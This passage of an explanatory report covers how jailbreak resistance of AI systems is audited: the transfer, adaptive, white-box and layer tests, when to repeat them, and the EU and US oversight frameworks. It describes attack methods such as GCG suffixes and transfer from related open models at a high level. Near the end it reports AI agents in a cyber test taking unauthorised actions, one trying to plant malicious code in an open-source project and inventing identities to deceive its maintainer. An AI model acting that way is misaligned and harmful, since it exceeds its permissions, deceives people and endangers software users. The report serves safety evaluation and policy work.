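- The version of the system, the app or interface used, and the dates of the first and last query.

Minor test settings can change the results. Luo and Han let the target models answer with some randomness, so repeated tries could differ, but turned randomness off for the judge. They also set generous limits on answer length, since a short limit could cut off an answer before the harmful part. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not simply exploited a flaw in the scoring.

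Auditors should also state in the report what they did not test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships with the developer, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Her company sells such assessments, so she has an interest here, but her advice would also make it harder for the company to hide a weak audit.

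An accurate summary of the transfer test in the invented audit could read: "Attacks from three open models succeeded on none of 200 requests to the public app in the first week of December, with 15 tries each. This puts the success rate of these attacks below about 1.5%. Other attacks succeeded on 30 of the same requests."

### When to repeat the tests

Test results go out of date when the system changes, and also when attackers get better tools. A fixed schedule catches only some of these changes. Desai describes a new certification scheme for AI agents with retesting every quarter, but a provider could loosen a filter the day after a test. It makes sense to combine a schedule with specific triggers:

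| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | All four tests |
| A filter, its threshold or the hidden instructions | The transfer, adaptive and layer tests |
| Someone releases an open model closely related to the target | The transfer test, with the new model as a source |
| Someone releases a much stronger open model | The adaptive test, with the new model writing attacks |
| Customers can now fine-tune the model | All four tests, with fine-tuning included |
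| Someone may have stolen the weights | The white-box test, with fine-tuning included |

When a close relative of the target model is released, the target can become easier to attack even though its provider has changed nothing. In Tan and colleagues' tests, suffixes computed on a model's parent transferred better than those computed on unrelated models. In the invented audit, white-box attacks on the bare model succeeded on 138 more requests than transferred attacks did, and a close relative could let an outsider succeed on some of those requests. The relative might come from another company that trained an open model on the chatbot's answers, so the provider has to watch for releases other than its own.

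Small changes to safeguards can also limit whether test results for one model apply to another. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 lets users at all access levels look for vulnerabilities in source code. Testing Fable 5's filters on such requests would therefore be a poor guide to how Opus 5 handles them.

### How developers and governments test now

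Published testing already includes some adaptive attacks and some tests without safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports attacks on the cyber safeguards by company staff and outsiders. It also concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The card for Opus 5 includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. These tests measure what the model can do rather than how easily someone can jailbreak it.

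Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini describes adaptive prompt-injection attacks that the company runs continuously against successive versions of the model. The AI Security Institute tested jailbreaks of OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters using accounts exempt from bans, which gave its testers far more tries than an ordinary attacker would get. But unless testers publish how much more often attacks succeed with access to a model's weights, outsiders can't tell how much its safety depends on keeping those weights secret.

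Outsiders also review the system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The aim was to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to test the models. Such a review can show that a baseline or date is missing, but it can't supply the missing measurement.

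Government testers depend largely on developers for access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not let the AI Security Institute test the model before its September 2026 launch, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

A June 2026 US executive order set up what Mondaq describes as a voluntary framework for government access to some advanced models before release. The order also calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, so part of the government's evaluation will be hidden from the public, as the law firm King & Spalding points out. Classified results may help the government and the developer, but customers can't use them to compare systems.

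### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on outside evaluators. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A signatory is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies, or that it could not find a suitably qualified evaluator.

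The "similarly safe" exemption is risky when applied to jailbreaks because it relies partly on comparable benchmark scores. Models that perform similarly on ordinary tests can differ greatly under attack, as Llama-2-7B-Chat and Meade and colleagues' copy of it did. A company that claims this exemption should at least have to show similar results in the adaptive and white-box tests.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models, not of AI systems. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously checking whether their safeguards work. The focus on models fits the white-box test, and the continuous checks fit the layer test. But the Code doesn't define appropriate access for an outside evaluator, so one company might offer a version without filters and another only the public service.

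The developer has to submit a safety report before it releases a model and update the report as risks change. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says this report should cover external evaluations. The release of a closely related open-weight model would be a good reason to update it, because such a release can make existing safeguards less effective.

### The White House accord

The American commitments are less specific. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four parts:

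- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the findings and oversees the response.

The accord creates no new legal duties, but in December the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then, but there is no date for the auditors to finish their work.

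It isn't clear that the auditors will test for jailbreaks. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", and the planned controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. People getting harmful answers out of a chatbot is a different problem, although a jailbreak could contribute to both.

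Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In the invented audit, one auditor could run only the transfer test and truthfully report 0 successes in 200. Another could run all four tests and report that white-box attacks broke 75% of requests on the bare model. The company with the more thorough audit would look worse, even if the two systems were identical.

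To prevent this, the companies could agree on a minimum set of tests before the first audits begin. They have already promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Congress could also legislate. ML Strategies describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that proposes third-party audits and a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

### Objections to deeper testing

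When the EU published its Code, some industry groups called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The work required varies enormously between tests. A transfer test with 200 requests and 15 tries each needs 3,000 answers per attack method, and a computer can judge most of them. Running GCG separately for each of the 200 requests would take about 51 million model queries, or about 256,000 per request. Human testing can take thousands of hours, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers.

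These figures are a better argument for staged testing than for less testing. A provider can repeat the transfer test automatically after every change and save long adaptive and white-box tests for new models and major changes. Desai also warns that small developers can't afford the most expensive audits and argues that audit requirements should match the risk. A small company that fine-tunes a public model could start from the parent developer's results, but it would still need to test its own version, because fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen the model's defenses.

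Detailed reports can help attackers, since a published jailbreak can spread quickly and naming the filters in use may help someone get around them. But an auditor can publish success rates, numbers of tries and levels of access without publishing any attack that works. The auditor can send the attacks to the provider privately, so the provider can fix the problem before the report comes out. Keeping the test requests secret is also reasonable, since developers might otherwise train their models on them. Hiding the kind of access the testers had is harder to justify, because this information tells attackers little and readers need it to understand the results.

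The risk of leaks is a more serious objection to white-box tests, though providers can reduce it by running the testers' code on their own servers. Layer tests avoid most of this risk because the weights never leave the provider.

However, switching off safeguards has its own dangers. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes cyber tests in which the AI Security Institute turned off the providers' safeguards and gave AI agents internet access. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge, who rejected the code. Investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic paused some external cyber tests and tightened its containment and monitoring.

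The incident is a good reason to isolate such tests, but not a reason to avoid most of the tests described here. Checking whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer doesn't require internet access, and testers can study prompt injection with simulated email accounts and websites. An auditor who needs a live connection should have to justify it separately, and the provider should be able to cut the connection immediately.
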